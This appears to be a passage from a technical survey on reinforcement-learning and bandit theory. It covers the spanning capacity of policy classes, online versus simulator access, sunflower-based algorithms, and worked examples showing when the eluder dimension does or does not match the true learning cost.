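GOLF and OLIVE need a value class that contains $Q^\star$. Under the agnostic objective, the learner has only a policy class $\Pi$ and must find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $\Pi$, in any environment. As the examples of fixed action sequences and singletons showed, the VC, Littlestone and eluder dimensions of $\Pi$ do not determine how many samples this takes. Jia and colleagues proposed the spanning capacity instead, which counts the state-action pairs that policies in $\Pi$ can reach.

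### The largest haystack

In a deterministic decision process, every policy follows a single path. For a process $M$ and a step $h$, we can count the state–action pairs at step $h$ that lie on the path of at least one policy in $\Pi$. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps and all deterministic processes with the given states, actions and horizon:

$$\mathfrak C(\Pi)=\max_{h}\ \max_{M\text{ deterministic}}\ \big|\{(x,a): \text{some }\pi\in\Pi\text{ reaches }(x,a)\text{ at step }h\text{ of }M\}\big|.$$

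It measures the largest number of pairs that a learner may have to search to find a reward. In the process and at the step that give the maximum, one of the counted pairs could have a reward of 1, with no reward anywhere else. The learner would then have to search the counted pairs one after another, because an episode passes through only one pair at that step. Pairs that no policy in $\Pi$ reaches do not matter, because the learner competes only with policies in $\Pi$.

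In a deterministic process, each action sequence leads to one state-action pair at the last step. With enough states, the process can be a tree in which every sequence leads to a different pair, so for the simplest classes the spanning capacity is the number of sequences that the policies can produce. A singleton policy plays action 1 at most once in an episode, so the capacity of the singletons is $H+1$. For "$\ell$-tons", which play action 1 in at most $\ell$ states, the capacity is of order $H^\ell$. For the class of all policies it is $A^H$, unless the process has too few states for a full tree.

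The following table is for 20 decisions and two actions, with a large number $K$ of states at each step.

| policy class | number of policies | spanning capacity |
|---|---|---|
| singletons | $20K$ | 21 |
| 2-tons | about $200K^2$ | 211 |
| one free state per step | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| fixed action sequences | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| all policies | $2^{20K}$ | 1,048,576 |

In the third class, each step has one special state where a policy may choose either action, and every policy plays 0 in all other states. Paths can separate only at the special states, so each step adds at most one new pair. This class has as many policies as the class of fixed action sequences, and both classes have VC, Littlestone, eluder and threshold dimensions and star number all equal to 20. But the third class has capacity 21, while the fixed action sequences have capacity more than a million, so no formula that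 uses only these five dimensions and the size of the class can give the number of samples.

### Why random transitions add nothing

Coverability takes the highest probability with which any policy in the class visits each state-action pair, and adds these up at the step where this total is largest. In a deterministic process, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so the total is the number of pairs the policies can reach, which is the count in the definition of spanning capacity. Jia and colleagues proved that processes with random transitions cannot have a larger coverability than the worst deterministic one, so the spanning capacity is exactly the worst-case coverability of the class.

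To see why, draw all the randomness in advance. For every state and action, pick a next state at random with the right probabilities, and call the resulting deterministic process $\hat M$. If each step has its own states, an episode never visits a state twice, so a policy's path through $\hat M$ has the same distribution as a real episode. Then

$$\sum_{x,a}\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\Pr\big[\pi\text{ reaches }(x,a)\text{ in }\hat M\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{x,a}\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb 1\{\pi\text{ reaches }(x,a)\text{ in }\hat M\}\Big]\;\le\;\mathfrak C(\Pi),$$

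because a maximum of averages is at most the average of the maxima, and the sum inside the expectation is a count in a deterministic process. (The proof in Li's thesis removes the randomness one step at a time. Its last line counts a pair twice if two paths lead to it, but the result is correct.)

### Capacity decides the cost with a simulator

With a generative model, the number of samples $n$ that a finite class needs satisfies, up to constants,

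$$\frac{\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\;\le\;n\;\le\;\frac{H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

The upper bound comes from trajectory trees that contain only the pairs some policy in $\Pi$ would reach. For the lower bound, Jia and colleagues turn the haystack into a bandit problem. Every pair in it gives a noisy reward with the same mean, except one whose mean is slightly higher. Even a learner that knows all the transitions has to sample each pair about $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times.

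Both bounds hold for every policy class. The older bound $\min\{A^H,|\Pi|,|\mathcal X|A\}/\varepsilon^2$ is tight only for the hardest classes. For the class with one free state per step, at accuracy 0.1 and failure probability 0.05, the upper bound is about 700,000 queries, compared with 1.8 billion episodes for importance sampling with random actions (both up to constants).

Trajectory trees can be built with a local simulator, which is weaker than a generative model because it can return only to states the learner has already seen. If the transitions are deterministic, the learner can return to those states by repeating its old actions, so the bounds also hold for online access.

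### Thresholds, linear policies and eluder dimension

Li relates the spanning capacity to the earlier dimensions for stationary classes, in which a policy's action depends on the label of a state but not on the step. With two actions,

$$\max\Big\{\min\{\mathrm{Sdim},H+1\},\ \min\{2^{\lfloor\log_2\mathrm{Tdim}\rfloor},2^H\}\Big\}\;\le\;\mathfrak C(\Pi)\;\le\;2^{\mathrm{Edim}}.$$

The threshold term comes from the same binary-search tree used for the valve policies. For the star term, the process follows the reference policy, and each departure from it leads to a separate branch.

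Linear policies in the plane choose between two actions according to which side of a line a point is on. On points along a second line, they act as thresholds, so their threshold dimension is infinite. Their spanning capacity is therefore $2^H$, although their VC dimension is 3. Even with a generative model, a learner needs on the order of $2^H/\varepsilon^2$ queries in the worst case. When $H$, the number of decisions, is 30, $2^H$ is over a billion. Li notes that this recovers an exponential lower bound for linear policies that Du and co-authors proved in 2019.

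The upper bound comes from counting the states where paths branch. At each branching state along a path, some policy in the class that has agreed with the path so far takes a different action. These states form an eluder sequence, so each path has at most $\mathrm{Edim}$ of them. A tree that branches at most $\mathrm{Edim}$ times along every path has at most $2^{\mathrm{Edim}}$ leaves.

However, this bound adds nothing new. Each policy reaches one pair per step, so the capacity is at most $|\Pi|$, and Hanneke's cardinality bound already gives $|\Pi| \le 2^{\mathrm{Edim}}$. Li acknowledges this and asks whether the exponential bound can be improved to a polynomial in the eluder dimension.

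Parities show that a class can have a small eluder dimension and a large capacity. On $D\le H$ bits, their eluder dimension is $D$. The input at step $h$ can contain bit $h$ and any selection of the earlier bits. A parity's action on this input reveals whether it uses bit $h$, because its previous actions have already revealed which earlier bits it uses. There are $2^{h-1}$ such selections, enough to give every node at step $h$ of the tree a different input. Each of the $2^D$ parities reaches its own leaf, so the capacity is $2^D$. Mou and colleagues could learn parities with regret of order $HD$ only because they excluded ties between actions.

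### Why capacity is not enough online

With online access and random transitions, the learner may never see the same state twice. The capacity is still a lower bound on the cost, but it no longer gives an upper bound. For large $H$ and every $\ell$ from 2 to $H$, Jia and colleagues found a class with capacity at most of order $H^{4\ell+2}$ for which every learner needs at least of order

$$\min\{\varepsilon^{-\ell},\,2^{H/3}\}$$

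episodes, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below order $1/H$ and $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ is at most $2^H$. The exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ grows with $\ell$, whereas with a generative model it is always 2. No fixed polynomial in the capacity, the horizon and $1/\varepsilon$ can therefore bound the number of episodes. For $\ell=\sqrt H$ and $\varepsilon=2^{-\sqrt H}$, the capacity is $2^{O(\sqrt H\log H)}$, but the learner needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes. These bounds show a gap only at fine accuracies. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/H$, the lower bound is about $H^\ell$, which is less than the limit on the capacity.

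In the construction, each episode starts in one of $2^{2H}$ combination locks, chosen at random. In a fraction of order $\varepsilon$ of the locks, following the best policy for all $H$ steps gives a final reward of 1 with probability ¾, and any departure from it lowers this probability to ½. In all other locks, the final reward is 1 with probability ½ whatever the learner does. Each lock has a good and a bad chain of states, but their labels are random, so the learner cannot tell from a transition that it has made a mistake.

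To tell a probability of ¾ from ½, the learner would have to play the same lock many times. With a simulator it can return to the same lock, but with online access it almost never meets the same lock twice. It can then only compare average rewards across locks, and the policies in the class disagree in so many states that an episode played for one policy gives little information about the others. The difficult part of the proof is keeping the capacity small despite this disagreement. Jia and colleagues use a random construction to show that such a class exists, but they do not have an explicit example.

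### Sunflowers

Singleton policies are easy to learn online because, in any episode, each one takes the same actions as one of $H+1$ policies: the one that always plays 0 and, for each step, the one that plays 1 at that step and 0 at all others. A learner that runs one of these $H+1$ policies at random in each episode follows the path of any given singleton with probability at least $1/(H+1)$.

Jia and colleagues generalise this with the sunflower property. A class $\Pi$ is a $(K,D)$-sunflower if there is a core of at most $K$ policies and, for each $\pi\in\Pi$, a set of at most $D$ "petal" states such that every stretch of a path $\pi$ could follow either is also possible under some core policy or passes through a petal state of $\pi$ after the stretch's first state. With the core above, singletons need no petal states, and the class with one free state per step can use the $H$ special states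 as petals.

Their algorithm, POPLER, estimates the values of all policies from shared data. For each policy it builds a small chain that contains only the start, the policy's petal states and the end. The chain records how likely the policy is to go from one of these states to the next, and how much reward it collects on the way. Between petal states the policy's path looks like that of a core policy, so data from random core policies can be reweighted for every $\pi$, with weights of at most $K$. The algorithm does this in two phases:

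1. It looks for petal states that some policy reaches with probability of at least order $\varepsilon/D$. When it finds one, it uses that policy to return there, continues with random core policies and adds the new data to the chains.
2. When it finds no more such states, it computes the value of every policy from its chain and returns the policy with the highest value.

Ignoring the rarely reached petal states costs each policy at most order $\varepsilon$, since it has at most $D$ of them. The spanning capacity limits the number of states the algorithm has to explore. Each one adds at least order $\varepsilon/D$ to the sum of the highest visiting probabilities, and at any step this sum is at most $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$. Up to logarithms, POPLER needs

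$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{HD^6\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^4}\right)K^2\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

episodes. The powers are large. For the class with one free state per step, the second term is smaller than the $2^H$ of importance sampling only for horizons of about 60 or more, even if we ignore its worse dependence on $\varepsilon$.

The sunflower property with small $K$ and $D$ is not sufficient without a small capacity either. No one knows whether the property is necessary, so agnostic learning with online access still has no counterpart to the theorem for generative models.

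### Returning to old states and starting in new ones

The spanning capacity is a worst case over environments, and the coverability of a particular process can be far smaller. Jia and colleagues conjectured that coverability might determine how many queries it takes to learn in that process with a generative model. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that it does not. Their counterexample, Li's combination lock, takes exponentially many queries although its coverability is a small constant.

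The policy class in this example even satisfies policy completeness, a stronger condition than containing the optimal policy. Policy completeness requires that for every $\pi\in\Pi$ and every step, some policy in $\Pi$ takes the best action at that step in all states, given that $\pi$ takes over afterwards. By contrast, Mhammedi and co-authors showed in 2024 that a local simulator and a value class $\mathcal F$ containing $Q^\star$ are enough to learn with a number of samples polynomial in the coverability and in $\log|\mathcal F|$. For the lock, however, a value class with a candidate for every possible labelling of the observations is so large that $\log|\mathcal F|$ is exponential in $H$.

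The learner might instead receive a good starting distribution for every step, known as exploratory resets. Under policy completeness, this is enough. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) works backwards from the last step. At each step, it chooses the policy that does best on average from the reset distribution, given its choices for later steps. The number of samples it needs is polynomial if no policy visits any state much more often than the resets do.

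Without completeness, resets can be useless. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add "distractor" states to the lock, which episodes from the real start never reach. The correct actions lead through them as they do through the good states, but at the last step the rewards for the two actions are swapped. The resets start in a good state with probability ¼, in a distractor with probability ¼ and in a bad state, where the final reward is a fair coin toss, with probability ½. From there, the fixed action sequences have the following chances of a reward:

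| action sequence | from good states | from distractors | from bad states | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all actions correct | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| only the last action wrong | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| an earlier action wrong | ⅛ | ⅛ | ¼ | ½ |

Episodes that start from the resets give the same rewards for every sequence, so the learner has to search from the real start, which takes exponentially many episodes. The resets cover the process well by the usual measure, since no policy visits any state more than six times as often as the resets sample it.

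In this example the optimal policy is not in the class, because it would have to take different last actions in good states and distractors. For classes that contain the optimal policy, nobody knows whether resets are enough. PSDP can fail even with only two decisions. At the last step, two actions look almost equally good from the resets, and PSDP may pick the slightly worse one. With that choice fixed, resets to a state never reached from the real start make the wrong first action look better.

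A learner with resets and a local simulator can solve the lock with distractors. It can return to the same observation at the last step, try both actions several times and find out which kind of state it is in. Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended this idea to all processes with a small number $S$ of hidden states where each observation belongs to only one state, as with the robot in five rooms. Their algorithm, PLHR, builds a small table-based process, called a policy emulator, in which every policy in $\Pi$ has nearly the same value as in the real process.

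PLHR works backwards from the last step, using observations drawn from the resets as the emulator's states. To find out where an action leads, it samples a next observation and compares it with the emulator's states at that step. For each pair of these states, it has a test policy whose values from the two differ as much as possible. It runs the test policies from the new observation and rules out states whose values do not match the results. This requires one test policy per pair of states, instead of running every policy in $\Pi$.

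Small errors in these values could double at every step back and so grow exponentially in $H$. PLHR therefore checks the predicted values of the test policies with fresh episodes. If a prediction is off by more than a fixed tolerance, PLHR finds the faulty transition in the emulator, removes it and resumes from that step.

The guarantee requires that no state and action lead to any next observation more than $C$ times as often as the resets start there. Up to logarithms, including one of $|\Pi|$, PLHR then needs

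$$\frac{C^4S^{24}A^{30}H^{39}}{\varepsilon^{18}}$$

samples. With $C=S=A=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is below the $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ of random episodes only for horizons above about 455. A simpler version, for deterministic hidden transitions and a learner that can draw observations from any hidden state, needs about $S^5A^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$.

The next table shows when a learner with a policy class can succeed using a number of samples that depends polynomially on how well a process can be covered, rather than on the class's spanning capacity.

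| access | policy completeness | optimal policy in $\Pi$ | agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| local simulator or generative model | no | no | no |
| exploratory resets | yes | unknown | no |
| resets and local simulator | yes | yes, with few hidden states | yes, with few hidden states |

Expert advice can also remove the dependence on capacity, but only if the optimal policy is in the class. Suppose an expert reveals $Q^\star(x,a)$ for every action in each state the learner visits. Jia and colleagues show that if $\pi^\star\in\Pi$, polynomially many samples in $\log|\Pi|$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ suffice. Otherwise, the learner may still need on the order of $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ samples, even when some policy in the class earns as much as $\pi^\star$ from the starting state.

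## When must a learner pay the eluder dimension, and when does it overstate the cost?

With a generative model, the lower bound in terms of spanning capacity holds for every policy class. A "lower bound" in terms of the eluder dimension can mean three things. The first is that for each $d$, some class of eluder dimension $d$ is hard for every learner. The second, which is much stronger, is that every class of eluder dimension $d$ is hard. The third is only that a particular algorithm, usually an optimistic one, needs a number of samples that grows with $d$ on some class where another algorithm might do better.

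Russo and Van Roy's example, in which only one of $n$ actions gives a reward, shows that for each value of the eluder dimension, some class is hard to learn. Wen and Van Roy proved an eluder-based lower bound for decision processes in 2017, but Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues point out in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that it also relies on a specially constructed class. Not every class of a given eluder dimension is hard under ordinary regret, and adding ten actions to Russo and Van Roy's example is enough to show this.

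### Ten actions that give the answer away

Suppose there are 1,024 arms, numbered from 0 to 1,023. One arm gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, with no noise. There are also ten other actions, one for each binary digit of the good arm's number, which give a reward of 0.1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the good arm is number 5, or 0000000101 in binary, then of these ten only the actions for the last and third-last digits give a reward. A learner can play the ten actions to find the good arm's number and then play that arm from the eleventh play onward, so its total regret is at most 10.

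The class contains 1,024 functions, one for each possible good arm. The function for arm 0 is 0 on the other 1,023 arms, and among those arms the function for arm $i$ differs from it only at $i$. Those arms therefore form a star set with the function for arm 0 as the reference, and the eluder dimension is 1,023 at every scale below 1, the largest possible for a class of this size. The eluder dimension depends on the worst sequence of actions, so it is this large even though ten other actions would be enough to identify the good arm.

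An optimistic learner follows that worst sequence. Until it finds the good arm, some untried arm could still yield 1, while a digit action can never yield more than 0.1, so it tries the arms one by one and fails about 512 times on average. Thompson sampling does the same, because the best action of any function it draws is an arm. Doubling the number of arms doubles the length of this search but adds only one play for a learner that reads the digits. Foster and Rakhlin note that optimistic algorithms can in this way have regret exponentially larger than the optimal rate.

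With noise, the shortcut takes longer but is still faster than a search when there are enough arms. If rewards have a standard deviation of ½, reading one digit reliably takes about 1,000 plays, so reading ten digits takes longer than searching through 1,024 arms. But with 1,048,576 arms, about 24,000 plays are enough to read all twenty digits with 95% confidence, while a search has to try half a million arms on average.

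In a linear bandit with few nonzero weights, noise can remove the advantage entirely. Suppose only one of 1,024 weights is nonzero and equals 1, and an action is any vector of length 1. Dong and colleagues describe a binary search for noiseless rewards. The learner plays an action spread evenly over half of the coordinates, and a nonzero reward means that the weight is in that half. Ten plays locate it, although the eluder dimension is at least of order 1,024. (With several nonzero weights, positive and negative ones can cancel, so the learner should spread the action unevenly, at random.)

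An action spread over 512 coordinates, however, earns a reward of only $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$, so when the noise has standard deviation 1, detecting that reward takes on the order of 512 plays. The next test takes about 256, the one after that 128, and so on, for a total of about 1,000. Dong and colleagues prove that with such noise every learner needs at least on the order of $d$ plays to get near the best action, where $d$ is the number of weights.

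### Few actions and many contexts

In a contextual bandit with $A$ actions, SquareCB has regret of order $\sqrt{AT\log|\mathcal F|}$ whatever the eluder dimension, and no algorithm can improve on this rate for all finite classes. With two actions, a million functions and a million rounds, this regret bound is about 5,300, up to constants. The eluder dimension of such a class can reach 999,999, and then the standard regret bound for optimistic algorithms exceeds the number of rounds.

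The eluder dimension becomes relevant again when the goal is better than $\sqrt T$ regret on an easy problem, such as one where the best action is clearly better than the others or the rewards have little noise.

### When the best action is clearly better

Suppose that in every context the best action beats all others by at least $\Delta$. In a multi-armed bandit, which has only one context, regret can then be as low as order $A\log T/\Delta$. The analogous bound for contextual bandits, $A\log|\mathcal F|/\Delta$ up to logarithms of $T$, does not hold in general, because some classes force a regret of order $|\mathcal F|/\Delta$, as Foster and colleagues recall.

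The optimistic algorithm does benefit from a gap if the eluder dimension $d$ is small. Each wrong choice loses at least $\Delta$, so the width in that round is at least $\Delta$. By the counting lemma, this can happen in only about $4\beta d/\Delta^2$ rounds, where $\beta$ is the squared radius of the confidence set. The $k$-th largest width is at most about $\sqrt{4\beta d/k}$, and summing over those rounds gives a regret of at most about

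$$\frac{8\beta d}{\Delta}.$$

The number of rounds enters only through logarithms, even if an opponent chooses the contexts.

Foster and colleagues' lower bound for this setting uses the policy eluder dimension. Let $e$ be this dimension around a reference policy $\pi^\star$. The theorem says that

- for every policy class $\Pi$, every $\pi^\star\in\Pi$ and every gap $\Delta$ below 1/8,
- there is a value class $\mathcal F$ whose greedy policies are exactly the policies in $\Pi$, in which every function has gap $\Delta$ and some function $f^\star$ has greedy policy $\pi^\star$, such that
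- every learner whose expected regret is at most $\Delta T/(32e)$ on all problems with true function in $\mathcal F$ has regret of at least order $e/\Delta$ on some sequence of contexts when $f^\star$ is the truth.

To see where $e/\Delta$ comes from, we can build such a value class. For each policy $\pi$, let $f_\pi$ give the action $\pi^\star(x)$ the value $\frac12+\Delta$. If $\pi$ chooses a different action at $x$, $f_\pi$ gives that action $\frac12+2\Delta$, and it gives all remaining actions $\frac12$. Playing $\pi^\star(x)$ then doesn't help the learner distinguish these functions, because they all give that action the same value.

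The opponent presents each context of an eluder sequence $x_1,\dots,x_e$ for $T/e$ rounds. At $x_i$, some policy $\pi_i$ chooses a different action from $\pi^\star$, and the learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ plays of that action to rule out $f_{\pi_i}$. Each of these plays adds $\Delta$ to the regret if $f^\star$ is the true function. Plays at earlier contexts do not help, because $\pi_i$ agrees with $\pi^\star$ there. If the learner does not try the action and $f_{\pi_i}$ is the true function, it loses $\Delta T/e$ at this context alone, which would violate the condition on its regret. The learner must therefore try the different action at all $e$ contexts, which adds regret of order $e\cdot\Delta\cdot1/\Delta^2=e/\Delta$ when $f^\star$ is the true function.

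So every policy class is hard for some rewards, but not all. Another value class with the same greedy policies could reveal the answer, as the digit actions do. For a value class fixed in advance, Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound in terms of a weaker dimension. This dimension requires each new function to nearly agree with $f^\star$ at all earlier contexts on every action, including actions the learner would normally avoid. The problem with 1,024 arms has only one context, so its weak dimension is at most 1.

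If the contexts arrive at random, the star number can replace the eluder dimension in the regret bound. Foster and colleagues' algorithm AdaCB has regret of order $sA\log|\mathcal F|/\Delta$ up to logarithms of $T$, where $s$ is the star number of the policy class around $\pi^\star$. For valve policies on a gauge with 1,000 readings and a gap $\Delta$ of 0.1, this expression is about 280. If an opponent orders the readings, the lower bound is of order 10,000 for the worst value class. AdaCB does not require $\Delta$ as an input, and with suitable settings it also keeps the $\sqrt{AT\log|\mathcal F|}$ guarantee when there is no gap. In tests on more than 500 data sets, it usually matched or beat existing methods.

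When the number of rounds $T$ is large, the regret in a bandit without contexts is proportional to $\log T$, with a factor that depends on the particular reward function. *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an algorithm that attains the best possible factor for classes with bounded eluder dimension. The eluder dimension appears only in the lower-order terms of the bound, which depend on it polynomially.

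### When rewards have little noise

Let $\Lambda$ be the sum of the reward variances over all rounds. If the noise is low, $\Lambda$ is much smaller than $T$, and one might hope to replace $\sqrt{AT\log|\mathcal F|}$ with

$$\sqrt{A\Lambda\log|\mathcal F|}+A\log|\mathcal F|.$$

Bounds of this kind hold for multi-armed and linear bandits, but *How Does Variance Shape the Regret in Contextual Bandits?* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) proves with a simple construction that they fail for general classes.

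Suppose there are two actions and 1,000 contexts, each of which comes up 1,000 times. The safe action always gives a reward of ½. The risky action gives 1 in a single unknown context and 0 in the rest. There is no noise, so $\Lambda=0$, and the hoped-for bound is about 14. A learner that tries the risky action once in each new context fails about 500 times on average before it finds the right one, and loses ½ each time, or 250 in total. A learner that always takes the safe action loses ½ in each of the 1,000 rounds with the special context, or 500 in total. No strategy has average regret below about 250.

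In general, for every $d$, every number of actions $A\ge2$ and every noise level $\sigma\le1$, some class with eluder dimension at most $d$ forces a regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2\min\{A,d\}\,T}+\min\{d,\sqrt{AT}\}.$$

The first term comes from estimating noisy rewards. The second comes from searching for the right function, and it remains even when there is no noise. In the usual bounds, where the noise is constant, the first term hides the second.

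Jia and colleagues' VarCB algorithm comes close to matching this bound when the learner is told the variance at the start of each round. VarCB first keeps only the actions that are best under at least one function still under consideration. If two of these functions differ noticeably on a remaining action, it plays such an action to learn which function is right. The eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. Otherwise, VarCB explores like SquareCB.

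The table gives the bounds for $A\le d$, omitting constants and logarithms (including the logarithm of the class size). The lower bounds apply only up to $\sqrt{AT}$, because SquareCB has lower regret beyond that point.

| setting | lower bound | upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| variance set and announced before the learner acts | $\sqrt{A\Lambda}+d$ | $\sqrt{A\Lambda}+d$ |
| variance set after the learner acts | $\sqrt{d\Lambda}+d$ | $d\sqrt{\Lambda}+d$ |
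| learner has a class of full reward distributions | $\sqrt{d\Lambda}+d$ | $\sqrt{d\Lambda}+d$ |

In the second row, an opponent can add noise to the informative actions and leave the safe ones noiseless. The two bounds there differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$. In the third row, $\Lambda$ counts the variance of the actions the learner chose, and the upper bound is due to Kaiwen Wang and co-authors. If $\Lambda$ instead counts the variance of the noisiest action in each context and the noise is Gaussian, $\sqrt{A\Lambda}+d$ is again achievable. The search term $d$ appears in every case, but only because some class of that dimension forces it.

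### ReLU rewards are hard for everyone

The ReLU class has an exponentially large eluder dimension, and here the dimension does not exaggerate. Dong and colleagues consider rewards such as

$$\max(0,\langle\theta,a\rangle-0.9),$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown unit vector and the action $a$ is any vector of length at most 1. The best action is $\theta$ itself, which pays 0.1. A unit-length action pays nothing unless it is within about 26 degrees of $\theta$.

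In 20 dimensions, such a cap around $\theta$ covers one part in 72 million of the sphere. Until the learner sees a positive reward, each play rules out at most one cap of candidate directions. If $\theta$ is chosen at random, the learner needs at least 36 million plays for a fifty-fifty chance of seeing a positive reward. After that, about 20 more noiseless plays determine $\theta$, because the reward is linear inside the cap.

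With caps of this size, the ReLU class has a star set of at least 72 million points around the zero function, so its eluder dimension is at least 72 million at any scale below 0.1.

If the best reward is $\varepsilon$ instead of 0.1, the number of plays grows as $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$ in $d$ dimensions. (Dong and colleagues give the exponent as $d-2$, which fits if $\varepsilon$ is a distance between actions but is too large if it is a difference in reward.)

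The difficulty comes from the flat region, where rewards give the learner no information about which direction to try. A single unit with a strictly increasing link and slopes bounded away from zero has no such region, and its regret is polynomial in the dimension. But a two-layer network can represent a linear function plus a narrow bump. Any learner guaranteed to find the global maximum must search for the bump, even if the true reward is linear. The optimistic learner that Dong and colleagues showed to be exponentially slow on linear rewards is slow because it carries out this search.

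The ViOlin algorithm aims for a local maximum instead. It fits a model to predict the reward at its latest actions, along with the slope and curvature there, and then plays the action with the highest predicted reward. If a small change to the action would improve the reward, a model with the right slope and curvature will predict the improvement. For smooth two-layer networks, ViOlin's regret compared with an approximate local maximum grows as $T^{3/4}$ and depends on the number of inputs only through logarithms. But ViOlin estimates slopes from tiny differences in reward, so it works only when rewards are noiseless.

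### Ridge and polynomial bandits

For some smooth nonlinear rewards, the problem is moderately hard but optimism makes it harder. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*, study rewards of the form $f(\langle\theta,a\rangle)$ with a known link $f$, an unknown unit vector $\theta$ in $d$ dimensions and noise of standard deviation 1. For the cubic link $f(x)=x^3$, the best possible regret is, up to logarithms,

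$$\min\{T,\ d^3+d\sqrt T\},$$

compared with $\min\{T,d\sqrt T\}$ for linear rewards.

The term $d^3$ is the cost of a "burn-in" period, in which the learner looks for any action that points roughly towards $\theta$. A random unit vector has an inner product of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $\theta$, so its mean reward is only about $d^{-3/2}$. If $x$ is the inner product the learner has reached, one play gives it information of at most order $f(x)^2/d$. Adding up the plays needed to raise $x$ to ½ gives a lower bound of order

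$$d\int_{1/\sqrt d}^{1/2}\frac{\mathrm d(x^2)}{f(x)^2}$$

on the length of the burn-in, again up to logarithms. With $u=x^2$ and the cubic link, this is $d\int_{1/d}^{1/4}u^{-3}\,\mathrm du\approx d^3/2$, and almost all of it comes from values of $x$ near $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=100$, the learner needs about a million plays before it has a useful direction. Its total regret then hardly grows until about $10^8$ plays, when $d\sqrt T$ overtakes $d^3$.

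Rajaraman and colleagues match the $d^3$ with a two-stage algorithm. It first improves its direction step by step, taking a higher average reward to mean a better direction. Once the inner product reaches ½, it treats the reward as approximately linear.

The eluder dimension of the cubic class is of order $d^3$, up to logarithms. It cannot be larger, because a cubic function is linear in about $d^3$ products of coordinates. To see that it is this large, take $m$ random unit vectors and the function that each of them defines. Each function is 1 at its own vector and about $d^{-3/2}$ at the others, so its squared values there sum to only about $m/d^3$, and $m$ can be of order $d^3$. The logarithm of the covering number is of order $d$, up to a logarithm, so the standard bound is

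$$\sqrt{d^3\cdot d\cdot T}=d^2\sqrt T.$$

For long runs this bound is larger than the true regret by a factor of $d$, and it is uninformative until $T$ exceeds $d^4$, which is $10^8$ plays when $d=100$.

The algorithms are at fault as well as the analysis. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that optimistic algorithms based on the eluder dimension are suboptimal for ridge bandits, and so are algorithms that use the data only through a regression method. An optimistic learner always plays the best action of some function in its confidence set, which here means guessing $\theta$ outright rather than deliberately probing around a mediocre action it already knows to be better than random. For powers $f(x)=x^p$ with a whole number $p\ge2$, the burn-in takes about $d^p$ plays, while the standard bound becomes nontrivial only after about $d^{p+1}$.

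### Measuring the dimension near the truth

A regret bound can also be too large because it doesn't depend on how good the best action is. If the learner minimises costs between 0 and 1 and the best action has mean cost $c^\star$, a first-order bound has a leading term proportional to $\sqrt{c^\star T}$. When $c^\star = 0.001$, $\sqrt{c^\star T}$ is about 32 times smaller than $\sqrt T$.

In the logistic model with weighted sums between $-S$ and $S$, the smallest possible cost and the smallest slope of the link function are both about $e^{-S}$. Earlier regret bounds multiplied $c^\star$ by a dimension that could grow like $e^S$, which would cancel the whole gain from a small $c^\star$.

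Bakhtiari and colleagues argue that no analysis based on the global eluder dimension can avoid this. However, their lower bound on that dimension has an exponent of only $S/4300$, which cancels a tiny part of the factor $e^{-S}$, so the bound does not prove that the gain must disappear.

To fix this, they split the rounds by how wrong the learner's function is about the action played, measured by expected excess logarithmic loss. This error can exceed a threshold $\sigma$ in at most about $4\beta/\sigma+1$ rounds per unit of the dimension. Each of these rounds adds at most 1 to the regret, and their number grows only logarithmically with $T$. For the remaining rounds, the proof needs only a localised eluder dimension, which restricts the definition to scales of at most $\sigma$, so that only functions close to the true model on the earlier points count.

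For the logistic model with $d$ features, $\sigma$ can be about $e^{-S}/12$, and the localised dimension is of order $d$ up to logarithms. The regret of their optimistic algorithm is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$d\sqrt{S\,c^\star T}+d^2S^2e^S.$$

The exponential factor no longer multiplies $\sqrt T$, but it is still large. With ten features, $S=7$, and $c^\star=e^{-7}$, the second term dominates until about $4\times10^{13}$ rounds.

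Earlier algorithms for logistic bandits got a similar result with a warm-up phase, in which the learner plays a well-spread set of actions until its confidence set is small. This isn't feasible in a decision process, because the learner can't choose which states to observe. Localisation still works in that setting because it changes only the proof. Bakhtiari and colleagues replace the squared loss in GOLF with logarithmic loss, which penalises an error of 0.01 more heavily when the true cost is 0.001 than when it is 0.5. If an episode's costs sum to at most 1 and a second class contains all the Bellman updates, the leading term is proportional to the square root of the optimal policy's cost. It also contains the localised dimensions of the excess Bellman losses, summed over the $H$ steps.

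### Where the dimension matches the cost

The table leaves out constants and logarithms except where it gives numbers. $N$ is the number of functions in the class.

| class or problem | eluder dimension | true cost | verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| one good arm among $n$ | $n-1$ | order $n$ plays | needed |
| one good arm among 1,024, ten digit actions, no noise | 1,023 | 11 plays | exponentially too large |
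| one nonzero weight among $d$, no noise | at least order $d$ | $\log_2 d$ plays | exponentially too large |
| the same with constant noise | at least order $d$ | order $d$ plays | needed |
| contextual bandit with $A$ actions | up to $N-1$ | regret $\sqrt{AT\log N}$ in the worst case | not needed |
| the same with gap $\Delta$ and an opponent choosing contexts | policy eluder dimension $e$ | regret at least $e/\Delta$ | needed for some value class of every policy class |
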